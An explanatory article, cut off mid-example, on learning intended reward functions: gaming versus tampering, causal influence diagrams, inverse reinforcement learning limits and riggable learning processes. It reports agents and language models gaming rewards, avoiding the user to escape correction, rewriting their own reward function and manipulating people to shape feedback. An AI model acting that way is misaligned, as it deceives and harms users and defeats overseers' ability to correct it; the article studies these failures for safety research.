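# Learning the intended reward function: methods, assumptions and the problem of tampering

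## Intended reward, implemented reward and tampering

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. A chess agent might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Designers usually write the rule that computes the reward. If they get the rule slightly wrong, or if the agent can interfere with the system that applies it, the agent can earn a high reward without doing the intended task.

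In reward learning, designers try to get the reward function right by having the agent infer it from what people do, choose, correct or approve. But an agent that learns its reward this way may gain by influencing what it learns.

### States, policies and reward functions

The standard mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and two functions. A state *s* is a complete description of the environment at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board, and an action *a* is a move open to the agent. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. The reward function R(s) gives the number the agent receives in state *s*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

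A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in every state. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. It usually starts without knowing T or R and has to learn about both from experience. In many settings it also sees only a partial observation of the state, such as a camera image.

This model has a single reward function, which hides the problem. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, split it up by writing R(s; Θ), where the parameter Θ fixes which reward function is meant. Three quantities then need separate names:

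- The **intended reward function**, with parameter Θ\*, is the one whose maximization would amount to doing what the user wants. It need not exist anywhere as code.
- The **implemented reward function**, with parameter Θₜ at time *t*, is the program or trained model that actually computes the agent's reward.
- The **observed reward** is the number that the agent receives, R(Sₜ; Θₜ). The intended reward in the same state would have been R(Sₜ; Θ\*).

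The implemented function has a time index because it can change during an episode. In Everitt and Hutter's model, the probability of its next value Θₜ₊₁ depends on its present value, on Θ\*, on the state and on the agent's action. The dependence on Θ\* allows for a user who notices and corrects a mistake, and the dependence on the action allows for interference by the agent. Whether a change is a fault therefore depends on who caused it and for whose benefit.

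An experimenter who knows the intended reward function and hides it from the agent can measure the gap between observed and intended reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. In one environment, a shortcut runs through a hazardous area that the agent should avoid whether or not a supervisor is present. All four language models tested took the shortcut in both cases. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39 in the hidden, intended reward.

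Some of the shortfall in such tests comes from not knowing the task rather than from pursuing the observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao's prompts left out the purpose of each environment. When they told one model the goal of another grid, a boat race, its intended score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so not knowing the goal had caused a good part of its failure.

### Gaming and tampering

An agent can get unintended reward in two ways. In reward gaming, it exploits a mistake in the reward function without interfering with the reward process. In reward tampering, it interferes with that process.

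The boat race is an example of gaming. The agent earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles along a track, and the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini settled into repeatedly stepping onto and off one arrow tile, without changing how the environment computes reward. This earned it an observed reward of only 9.43, compared with 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps as intended.

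The standard example of tampering comes from the video game Super Mario World, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves. An agent could in theory use the bug to give itself a higher score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) list the parts of the reward process that an agent might tamper with: the feedback that trains the reward function, the observations it takes as input, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the reward.

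Everitt and Hutter sort tampering into three types and give hypothetical examples of each. An agent tampers with the reward function itself if it hacks the program that determines the reward. It tampers with the feedback if it prevents the user from commenting while it keeps exploiting a mistake, or if it manipulates the user into comments that raise its reward without benefiting the user. It tampers with the inputs if it falsifies the information the reward function receives. For example, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

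*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of this work, keeps only two types, function and input tampering, and treats the user's updates as one of the ways the implemented function changes. The older division is more useful for reward learning, because a learned reward function depends entirely on feedback, which an agent can corrupt without changing any code.

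Input tampering is the hardest of the three to distinguish from normal behavior. A robot that turns its head also changes the input to its reward function, and nobody would object to that. Everitt and Hutter therefore look at the relationship between the input and the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is part of normal operation, and tampering means pushing it outside the intended range. Gluing a picture over the camera lens is tampering because the image no longer depends on whether the task is complete. They also classify input tampering as a form of gaming, since the function itself stays intact and only its input is misleading. "Tampering" is the more informative label, because the agent has interfered with something between the world and the reward.

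Current usage is looser. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking, the usual umbrella term. Its classification still puts tampering in a separate class, along with rewriting software tests and exploiting logs, because the agent in these cases alters the medium through which people oversee it.

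Gaming and tampering need different remedies. A more accurate reward function can, at least in principle, prevent gaming, but it does not stop an agent that can replace the function. Leike and colleagues suggest that tampering may instead require protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback. Everitt and Hutter doubt that such protection will last forever, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. They look for designs that give the agent no motive to tamper, even if it can.

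It is uncertain how likely real systems are to tamper. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published experiments, covers a 2024 result in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, after a training sequence that may not arise in practice. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the tampering or the concern about it.

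### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter use a small grid to make the problem concrete. It contains an agent, one diamond, two rocks and a goal area, and the agent can push the objects around. The user wants the diamond in the goal area and the rocks out of it. At every time step the agent observes the reward

*(diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).*

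Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and together they make up the implemented reward function. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start out reversed, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. One tile represents the user, and when the agent steps on it, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. Two other tiles represent the parameters, and each time the agent steps on one, that parameter changes sign.

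The table compares three plans once the agent has the objects in place, assuming that the goal area has room for all the objects.

| Plan | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then fetch the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and fetch the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
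| Avoid the user, flip the diamond parameter, fetch everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent, which maximizes the sum of observed rewards, chooses the last plan. With both parameters at +1, the diamond and two rocks in the goal area give it a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 per step. It collects 60 over 20 steps, compared with 20 for the plan the user wanted. Under the intended reward function, each of those steps is worth 1 − 2 = −1, for a total of −20.

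The agent also loses no reward on the way to tampering. It can first push both rocks into the goal area, which earns 2 per step, and then walk to the diamond tile. Flipping that parameter does not lower the reward while the diamond is outside the goal area, and pushing the diamond in raises the reward to 3 per step. Tampering therefore earns more than gathering rocks alone in any episode long enough to complete these steps.

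In the middle plan, the agent keeps away from the user but never touches a parameter tile. Everitt and Hutter still count this as tampering, because they specify conditions under which the implemented function is supposed to operate, and one of them is that the agent does not walk around the user. If there were no user in the grid, the same rock-gathering would be ordinary gaming of a badly written function. The Markov decision process alone does not determine whether a behavior is tampering or gaming. To tell them apart, one must also specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and how its designers meant it to be updated.

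A correct initial reward function would not have helped. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an experiment with a variant of the grid in which the reward at first favors diamonds, as intended. The grid has more rocks than diamonds, and the agent can push around words that define the reward. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to make the reward favor rocks and then collect them. It got a higher observed reward than an agent designed not to tamper, but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

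### Reading a causal influence diagram

In the grid, changing the diamond parameter to +1 is an instrumental goal, which is something an agent has reason to bring about because it leads to more of what the agent optimizes. Neither the agent nor anyone else wants the parameter at +1 for its own sake. Researchers draw causal influence diagrams to find instrumental goals without working through every plan.

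A causal influence diagram is a graph with no loops and three types of node. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events, and diamonds for rewards, whose sum the agent maximizes. A solid arrow means that one variable causally affects another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the method with the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to turn on his lawn sprinkler. Jones cares about how green the grass is, which depends on the sprinkler and the weather. The weather also affects the forecast that Jones reads. Whether the morning newspaper has arrived has no effect on the grass. Jones would benefit from controlling the weather, but he can't, because the causal diagram has no arrow from the sprinkler to the weather.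 He can influence how green the grass is, because that is downstream of his decision.

Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from a decision to a reward. Otherwise, either the agent's decisions cannot affect the variable, or affecting it cannot change the agent's reward.

In the diagram for the rocks-and-diamonds grid, two kinds of path lead from the first action A₁ to the next reward R₂. The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ goes through the state and represents pushing objects into the goal area. The path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ goes through the implemented reward function and represents tampering. The user gets value from the state and hardly ever from Θ₂, so a good design would keep the paths through the state and remove those through Θ₂.

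*Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that the path criterion is sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. Soundness means that if there is no path through a variable, the agent has no instrumental reason to control it, whatever the probabilities and rewards. Completeness means that if there is a path, at least one choice of probabilities and rewards would create such a reason, so a path alone does not show that the agent has one in the actual environment.

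If someone removes the two rocks from the grid, the rock parameter still feeds into the reward formula, and the diagram still contains the path from the agent's action through that parameter. But the parameter now multiplies zero, so flipping it gains the agent nothing. Everitt and Hutter mention another exception, a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal, but showing that one is present requires the numbers.

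If every path from a variable to the reward passes through what the agent will later know and decide, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to learn more from it. Jones might pay for a more accurate forecast, but he would gain nothing from one rigged to predict sunshine. Asking a user a clearer question differs in the same way from pressuring the user into a convenient answer.

Researchers also use the criterion to compare designs. *MONA* (2025) applies it to a training method that judges each action by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, without counting later rewards. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from the present step to the end of the episode, while an agent trained this way has one over only the present step's state, reward and approval.

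Most agents make many decisions, however, and the proof covers only one. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways around this. An analyst can assume a fixed policy for all the other decisions, although in reality those policies might adapt. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the whole policy as one decision, but then cannot tell which action an incentive belongs to. The graph also shows only whether an incentive exists, not how strong it is.

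### Why learn the reward, and what that changes

If designers could write down the intended reward function, they would not need to learn it, though they would still have to protect it from tampering. For most useful work, they cannot write it down. Unlike games, tasks such as answering emails or running a business don't come with a score, and Leike and colleagues point out that the user has only an implicit understanding of the task. People can often recognize a good result without being able to say in advance what makes it good. Researchers have therefore proposed inferring the reward from human behavior, or using reward modeling, which trains a network on human feedback and uses its output as the reward.

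Learning the reward function adds a new directed path to the diagram, from the agent's decision to its reward. The agent's actions affect what people do and say, this feedback shapes the learned reward function, and that function determines the reward. Unless the designers break this path, influencing the feedback can be an instrumental goal for the agent. Researchers call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions can shift the expected result of learning.

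The rocks-and-diamonds grid already has this difficulty. The user tile is the only source of feedback, and a single visit corrects the reward function. Even with the two parameter tiles removed, that visit would lower the maximum reward the agent can collect from 2 per step to 1. An agent that maximizes the reward given by its present and future reward functions therefore has an incentive to avoid the user tile, even though it needs the feedback to learn the task.

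## What human behavior can reveal about a reward function

The user in the rocks-and-diamonds grid sets the agent's reward parameters to the intended values. Real users can't do this; they demonstrate a task, choose between two results or correct a mistake, and the agent has to infer what they want from what they did. For this inference it needs a human model, which gives the probability of each behavior under each candidate reward function.

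### From behavior to reward

Bayes' rule combines the human model with what the agent believed beforehand. For a reward function R and observed behavior D,

*P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).*

The prior P(R) is the probability of R before the agent sees any behavior. The likelihood P(D | R) is the human model. P(D) is the same for every candidate reward function and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

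In the Boltzmann model, the most common choice, people usually pick good actions but sometimes make mistakes, and they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The probability that a person in state *s* takes action *a* is proportional to exp(β Q\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always taking the best action. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, note that economists and cognitive scientists also use this model for imperfect decisions.

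Applied to a choice between two options, the same rule gives the Bradley-Terry model. If option A has total reward G(A) and option B has G(B), then

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (G(A) − G(B)))).*

With β = 1, a reward difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so the person picks the better option 73% of the time. A difference of 2 raises this to 88%. The model can also treat a correction as a choice of the corrected behavior over the original.

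Suppose an agent in the grid thinks it equally likely that a diamond in the goal area is worth +1 or −1. The user then chooses one diamond in the goal area over an empty goal area. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is 0.73 if a diamond is worth +1 and 0.27 if it is worth −1, so the agent is now 73% sure that the value is +1. A second such choice raises this to 88%, and five raise it to 99%. If the agent had assumed β = −1, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option, the same five choices would have made it 99% sure that the user wants diamonds kept out.

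Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's actions in an environment. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which derives a policy from a reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses for it. One is to help a machine imitate an expert, and the inferred reward need not match the expert's real aims as long as it helps the machine copy the behavior. The other is to find out what people prefer, which requires the inferred reward to match their preferences. Learning the intended reward function is the second use, which is much more demanding.

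### Rewards that fit the same behavior

If the human model assumes that people act optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because no action is better than another and so every action is optimal. In 2000, Ng and Russell showed that a reward function fits an observed policy exactly when, in every state, following the policy is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. A zero reward always meets this condition, with equality.

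The Boltzmann model rules out the zero reward unless the person really does act at random. Even so, many reward functions still fit, because of what researchers call potential shaping. Let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number. The shaped reward is

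*R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).*

If γ = 0.9 and the potential is 10 in one room and 0 everywhere else, entering that room adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two terms cancel. Along any route, the added terms cancel in this way until only the potential of the starting state is left, which is the same for every route. Shaping therefore changes the reward without changing which policy is best.

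Shaping can turn a reward that describes a person's goal into one that only describes their habits. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action. This reward reproduces any behavior exactly under maximal causal entropy, a model similar to the Boltzmann model except that people also value keeping their actions varied. If someone turns left 73% of the time, the reward is −0.31 for left and −1.31 for right, and the difference of 1 predicts 73% again. This reward is the true reward shaped by how good each state is, and it does not separately record where the person was trying to go.

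An action with several possible outcomes creates a further ambiguity. Suppose someone usually takes a random sweet from a bag of half mints and half toffees instead of a biscuit worth 0.5. Mints might be worth 2 and toffees 0, or the other way round. Either way, a random sweet is worth 1 on average, so both reward functions predict the same choices.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts:

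| Data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal person | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a Boltzmann person | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between outcomes that keep each action's average |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, and rewards that no trajectory can reach |
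| Boltzmann comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |

Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal more than perfectly consistent ones, because a person who always picks the better option reveals only the order of the options. If someone instead picks the better option 73% of the time in one comparison and 88% in another, we can infer that the difference in reward is twice as large in the second. But this works only if people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise don't provide this information.

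For an agent that will act in the environment where it learned, most of these ambiguities are harmless. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits the behavior ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. If the person is optimal, the inferred reward has the right best policies but may rank the others wrongly, which matters because reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy. A reward model fitted to comparisons of language-model answers also has an arbitrary zero level for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. This is harmless because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best.

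### Taking the reward to a new environment

Suppose someone refills the bag so that nine sweets in ten are mints. If mints are worth 2, a random sweet is worth 1.8 on average, and an agent choosing for that person should take from the bag. If toffees are worth 2, a random sweet is worth only 0.2 on average, and the agent should take the biscuit. Both reward functions fit the choices the agent observed equally well, and observing more choices with the old bag would not have shown which one was right.

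A different discount factor causes a similar failure. With γ = 0.9, the bonus of 9 for entering the room and the penalty of 10 for leaving it cancelled out. With γ = 0.5, an agent using the same shaped reward gains 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 by walking through a room that the person never cared about.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the environment can cause a large error. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the transition probabilities differ at all between the old environment and the new one, two reward functions that fit the old behavior equally well can be at distance 1 in the new one. In the sweets example, suppose mints are worth 1,000 and toffees −998, or the reverse, so that the average from an even bag is still 1. With 51% mints, the average becomes about 21 under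 the first reward function and −19 under the second. A limit on the size of rewards would exclude such extreme values. The proof covers every reward function that fits the old behavior, including ones a sensible learner would not consider.

Restricting the form of the reward helps only partly. If the reward depends on the state and action but not the outcome, the difference between the sweets disappears, though potential shaping remains. Econometricians knew this by 2002, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

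Watching people in several environments reveals more than watching them in one. Someone who chooses from the even bag and also from the one with 90% mints soon reveals which sweet they like. Kleine Büning and colleagues let the learner set up such tests. In their maze, the learning agent decides which doors to unlock before the person sets out for a target that the agent doesn't know. The person's route under each layout helps the agent narrow down where the target is. In their experiments, this gave a much better estimate of the reward than watching the person in one fixed maze. The agent influences what it observes, but only to learn more about the reward.

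*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls experiments of this kind a luxury. Often only existing records of behavior are available. The paper also cites work from 2021 showing that some predictions about new environments hold under every reward that fits the data. An agent may therefore be able to act safely on a reward it has only partly identified, provided its decision doesn't depend on the unidentified part.

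### Wants and ways of choosing

Observing a person in more environments helps only if the agent's model of how that person chooses is right. Suppose the agent must learn this model too, and it sees a user put a diamond in the goal area every time. The user may want diamonds there and be good at getting what they want, may want them kept out and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve that, or may want nothing and push diamonds by rote. All three accounts predict the same actions in every environment, but a helpful agent should fetch diamonds under the first and remove them under the second, and under the third it has no reason to do anything.

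Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general argument. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner *p* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Behavior reveals only the policy π that results from applying the planner to the reward. Even an agent that knows what the person would do in every possible situation knows only that p(R) = π.
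2. Every reward function is compatible with this. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always outputs π.
3. Scientists normally choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Here, that means the pair with the shortest computer program.
4. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π, because applying the planner to the reward produces π. But a short program can turn π into each of three absurd pairs: a rote planner with zero reward; a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else; and the exact negative of that second pair. All three are therefore close to the minimum.
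5. If the correct pair (p, R) fits, then so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. The two minus signs cancel and add almost nothing to the program's length.
6. The correct pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to record how each bias works.

So a preference for simplicity will not lead the agent to the correct reward function, and may lead it to the opposite one. In a short talk, Armstrong gave "humans are fully rational" as a typical example of a simplest explanation. It implies that every decision anyone has ever made was the best possible one.

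The first five steps are solid, given a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. The sixth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed their offers more for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include such details, along with many judgments about what counts as a mistake, and these judgments differ between cultures and even individuals.

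One can object that these details are already part of the policy. If people act by pursuing goals with biased methods, the shortest program that reproduces their behavior might contain the correct planner and reward as components. The correct pair would then be as simple as the rote one, and a fairly weak extra assumption could be enough to choose between them. This is a good objection to the sixth step, but it doesn't answer the fifth, because the negative pair is still as simple as the correct one.

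Another objection is that the same argument would show that simplicity is useless in physics, since one can also write down a physical theory with two minus signs that cancel, yet nobody draws that conclusion. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that it doesn't matter in practice which of two physical theories a physicist uses if their predictions are identical. The choice between reward functions does matter, because the agent uses the reward function to decide what to do, and R and −R call for opposite actions.

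The practical response is to add assumptions from outside the behavioral data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think people must share many of them, since people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. Sometimes the assumption is very simple. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses a player who is serving, whose reward can be assumed to be 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. With the reward fixed, one can infer the player's beliefs from their choices.

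Evidence can also come from inside the decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he has played so confidently. The same call fits two exactly opposite reward functions. But if Alice were a computer program, an inspector could see whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards and called when they were above one half, or estimated them from Bob's manner and called when they were below one half. The inspector would still have to be sure that a variable labeled as the chance of winning represents that chance, which is much harder with a human brain.

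In terms of Bayes' rule, Armstrong and Mindermann's result is that P(D | R) is undefined until someone assigns probabilities to the different planners. A human model supplies these probabilities, and even choosing β = 1 over β = −1 is a normative assumption. Without such an assumption, whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward function on which it does at least half as badly as the worst case. Making an assumption allows learning to proceed, but the results depend on whether the assumption is true.

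### How wrong a human model can be

No simple model of human behavior is exactly true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes behavioral misspecification, in which people don't decide as the model assumes, from statistical misspecification, in which the fitted functions are not flexible enough. A bigger network can fix statistical misspecification but not behavioral misspecification.

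Earlier work reviewed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) established that standard fitting methods recover the true parameters of the Bradley-Terry model when the data follow it. Human comparisons violate the model in several known ways. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different feature decides each comparison, and no single score per option can reproduce such a cycle. People also disagree with one another. If half the annotators always choose A and half always choose B, the fitted model scores A and B as equally good, although no annotator considers them equal. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the different types of annotator behind such data, and identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

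The usual models of demonstrations assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists find that people discount short delays more steeply than long ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that for such people inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. The usual models also treat a person's policy as fixed, although a demonstrator may still be learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption.

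Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an algorithm with the wrong human model still arrives at an equivalent reward function. An algorithm that assumes optimal behavior tolerates no error, while one that uses the Boltzmann model tolerates some. If the agent needs only the best policy for the environment it learned in, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact frequencies. If the agent needs the correct ranking of all policies, only a wrong β is tolerable, since it just multiplies the reward by a constant.

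If a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 10, fitting a Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives a difference of 1 in both cases. The inferred rewards rank the options correctly but don't show that one choice matters ten times as much as the other. An agent would need that information to make trade-offs.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about how the environment works. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that very mild misspecification, including a slightly wrong discount factor, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In 2022 they had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

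These are worst cases, and some of them are unlikely. According to one theorem, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward, but its proof uses rewards very close to zero. If two options differ in reward by 0.01, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the better one is chosen 50.25% of the time, and an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. With a difference of 1, the error would have to exceed 23 points. Skalse and Abate suggest setting a minimum size for rewards to exclude such cases, and they cite experiments from 2021 in which better human models reduced the errors.

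*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more favorable result. It assumes that the expert is slightly mistaken about the task but acts on the same, nearly correct reward function in every environment. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. The assumption doesn't hold if the expert's mistakes depend on the situation, which an agent can change.

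Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising as a present-day case. A system shows people manipulative ads, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. A model of human behavior that treats all purchases as equally rational will support that conclusion. Even an agent that knows some purchases are less rational than others may have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose it can get a total reward of 10 by serving a person's present preferences, or it can first change how the person behaves. It assigns only a 1% probability to the new behavior expressing what the person truly wants. It could get 500 in that case and would still get 8 otherwise. The expected reward from manipulation is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 8 = 12.92, which is more than 10, so an agent that maximizes expected reward manipulates the person.

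## When an agent can steer what it learns

The agent in the last calculation gains by changing how a person behaves and then learning from the new behavior. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out which ways of learning a reward function allow this. "Online" means that the agent learns its reward function and maximizes it during the same run. Usually these are separate stages, and the agent is not yet pursuing the learned reward while people give feedback. An agent that learns online is already pursuing it, so it can influence the feedback to get more reward.

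### What counts as learning a reward function

In this theory, the agent takes an action a₁, receives an observation o₁, takes an action a₂, and so on. A complete history hₙ records the actions and observations from all *n* steps of the episode, and a partial history hₘ records only those from the first *m*. The environment μ gives the probability of each observation, given everything that came before it. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. A reward function R here assigns each complete history one number, the total reward of the episode.

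A reward-function learning process, ρ, is a rule that assigns a probability to every reward function after every complete history:

*P(R | hₙ, ρ).*

This definition also covers rules that few people would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an essay introducing the theory, describes a coin that someone has tossed and left on a rock. Suppose an agent will visit the rock in an hour and adopt one reward function if it sees heads and another if it sees tails. It initially gives each a 50% probability and updates when it sees the coin, like any learner. But if the agent can pick up the coin and put it back with either side showing, it can choose its own reward function.

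To separate such cases from real learning, Armstrong and colleagues look at averages of reward functions. Since a reward function is just a number for each history, one can add two of them or take half of each. The expectation of a learning process after a complete history is the average of all reward functions, weighted by their probabilities:

*e(hₙ) = Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R.*

If the agent ends up 50% sure of each of two reward functions, its expectation is half of one plus half of the other.

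The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value, which is

*V(π) = Σ P(hₙ | π, ξ) × Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R(hₙ).*

The outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner one over reward functions. For each way the episode could go, the agent scores the whole episode with the reward function it would have learned by the end. An action can therefore raise the value in two ways, by improving what happens or by changing the function used to score it.

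*Reward function learning the learning process*, an earlier essay on the same theory, gives an example. A robot can cook or wash, and a lever determines which task earns reward. The robot's best plan is to cook two pizzas, then walk to the lever and set it to cooking. It goes to the lever only so that the pizzas it has already cooked earn reward.

### Two conditions on the learning process

A learning process ρ is **unriggable** for the prior ξ if, after every partial history hₘ, the sum

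*Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × e(hₙ)*

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. The sum is the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with. An agent with an unriggable process can still decide how much to learn. If it can only look at the coin, looking takes it from 50% to certainty, but it is equally likely to become certain of either reward function, so the average stays where it was. Turning the coin over moves the average. Unriggability is a form of a general rule about evidence: before you look, the probability you expect to hold afterwards has to equal the one you hold now.

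A process is **uninfluenceable** for ξ if there is a rule η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every reward function and every complete history

*P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ),*

where the sum runs over environments. In words, the environment settles the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. The agent can investigate this fact but has no way to alter it.

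Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Whatever an agent plans to do, the average of its possible later beliefs about the environment equals its present belief. If the reward function depends only on the environment, the agent's plans can't change the average reward function either.

### Asking a parent about a career

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child takes a single action, asking either the mother or the father, and hears "banker" or "doctor". The child then adopts the matching reward function and considers the question closed. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks.

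There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers that the parents would give. The rule is always the same, but its properties depend on the child's prior:

| The child's prior | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with each answer equally likely | ½ banker + ½ doctor, worth 5.5 | ½ banker + ½ doctor, worth 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
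| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | ½ banker + ½ doctor, worth 5.5 | ½ banker + ½ doctor, worth 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker, worth 10 | Doctor, worth 1 | Riggable |

If the parents are sure to agree, the right career is already a fact about the child's family, and asking either parent reveals it. The rule η assigns the banker function to the environment where both say banker and the doctor function to the environment where both say doctor.

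If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child has nothing to find out. Its choice of which parent to ask determines its career, and it asks the mother because banking gives a reward of 10.

When all four pairs are equally likely, the child can't shift the average, because each parent says "banker" half the time. Yet no rule η could produce this learning process. Suppose one did, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to the banker function in the environment where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor".

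1. The child asks the mother and hears "banker". Two environments remain, equally likely: the one where both parents say banker, and the one where only the mother does. The child is now certain of the banker function. Two probabilities average to 1 only if both are 1, so *p* = 1.
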